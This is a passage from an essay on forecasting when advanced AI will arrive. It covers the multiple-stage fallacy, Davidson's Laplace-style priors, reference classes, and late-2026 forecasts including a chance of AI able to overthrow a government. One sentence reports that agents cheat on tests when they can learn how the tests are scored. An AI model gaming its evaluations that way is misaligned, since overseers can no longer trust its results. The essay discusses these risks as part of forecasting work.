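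Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early stages had gone well. Anyone who had watched Trump win four stages would have stopped thinking of him as a long shot. People also avoid extreme probabilities, and the small errors this causes compound across stages. If the true chance of each of ten steps is 80% and a forecaster says 70%, the product is 2.8% instead of 10.7%.

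Fast progress on one step can also make up for slow progress on another, so AI could beat the average pace overall without beating it on every step. Better algorithms, for example, would reduce the number of chips that an AI needs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the objection and replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout. Multiplying those is correct, and it lets people check each assumption later. Silver's forecast is also famous because it missed, so it cannot show how often long chains give answers that are too low. Events since 2023 are more damaging, because they count against several of the lowest estimates in the chain and not clearly against any of the higher ones.

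### Davidson's starting probability

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson ignored the details of AI. He asked what someone should believe about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. By AGI he meant programs that do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

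The starting point was a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, and the first year's chance was 1 in X, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next m years is:

m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets X at 2. AI research began in 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, and the rule gives a 16 ÷ (2 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because it assumes that researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. He used four reference classes to find a more sensible X.

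| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

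For the top row he listed 11 scientific achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the list has the opposite bias to a list of stalled technologies, and he lowered his estimate to correct for this. The third row is a check on the method. If researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and each had a high yearly chance of success, the method would predict several revolutions a decade, which history does not support.

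With X at 300, the formula gives 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%, by 2036. Calendar years may be the wrong unit, though, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing quickly. Davidson's central estimate rose to 8% when he counted growth in total research effort, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power. His overall estimate, a weighted average that included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

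Updated to the end of 2026, the calendar version gives an even lower probability. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%. The formula counts 2026 as another failure, although that year AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to adjust for other evidence, and most of that evidence since 2021 supports a higher estimate.

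### Which class to use

History supports using failed forecasts as the reference class for AI. Promoters of every stalled technology had a specific reason to think theirs was different, and the outside view exists because such reasons are persuasive and often wrong. Forecasts about AI have failed too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The weakness of this class is that it mixes technologies that already worked and were improving with ones that nobody had built.

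Others compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the economy over decades. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan applied this view to AI research. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. He argued that many teams have since reached that point but release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. General-purpose technologies are a good guide to how quickly advanced AI would change the economy, but a weaker guide to when developers will build it. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up counts against using them to forecast that date.

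The third candidate is the growth of computing power. Sarma and colleagues give three reasons to take it seriously: it follows from the economics of hardware, investors have bet their own money on it, and the link between computing power and performance has been regular. They also warn that the field has no body of settled forecasts to check its methods against.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that extended such trends and now allows a partial check on them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which later data raised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the result was unflattering. The forecast was a third to a half too fast, which is still far closer than the hydrogen storage targets were. However, genome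 forecasters also had an excellent trend, and it did not predict how patients would benefit.

A person can accept a technological trend without expecting an intelligence explosion. The writer Ramez Naam was describing solar power's falling costs by 2011, when the IEA was still underestimating solar. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he is sceptical that AI will rapidly improve itself.

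A forecast of when developers will build advanced AI should give the most weight to computing power, because it is the only reference class that measures something about AI itself. Failed forecasts are a reason to widen the range of dates and move its middle later.

### The forecasts of late 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates closer, partly because of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained his change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), then hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports the forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026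 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumption about bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A 1 in 3 chance of AI able to overthrow a government within a year | Nobody slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Automated research soon removes AI's other weaknesses |
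| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Computers can check most AI research, as they can mathematics |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of the same before 2029, and full automation by 2040 as a median | Limited chips and data hold back self-improvement |

The forecasters define their targets differently, so their dates are not directly comparable. Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on one reading of METR's numbers. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI caused less than half of the increase, as Tadepalli thinks, the multiplier would be below 1.5 and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

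Patel argues that AI research suits today's models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want proofs and also new concepts, of which AI has produced few. AI companies mainly want a training method that measurably works, so a machine that keeps trying combinations of known ideas would be valuable even if it never produced a deep one. The researcher Cindy Wu objects that somebody must first define the measure, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into scores that models cannot game.

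*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This answers only part of the objection, because models improved smoothly at predicting text for years while remaining poor at ordinary office work, and agents still cheat on tests when they can find out how the tests are scored.

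Erdil's doubt is about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse when this loop would speed up. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and suppose that doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.4 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes about 30% less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. The loop therefore speeds up only if r is greater than 1.

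That calculation leaves out the chips that experiments need. If chips are scarce, their supply matters more than r. Erdil thinks the evidence cannot yet support high confidence in a long-running loop, and gives it a 10–20% chance over three years. He expects models in 2027 to beat any video game on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he is not pessimistic about AI in general.

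The history of stalled technologies should change some of these forecasts more than others. Erdil has already allowed for scarce chips and data, so a further discount for those bottlenecks would count them twice. Christiano's and Lifland's forecasts assume that nobody slows down, so they leave out the possibility that companies or governments halt development because they cannot control the models. Christiano himself wants such a pause. Applying the example's ratio of 0.7 for the control problem alone lowers a 50% forecast made on that assumption to about 41%. An accident as serious as the ones that stopped gene therapy trials would lower it further.
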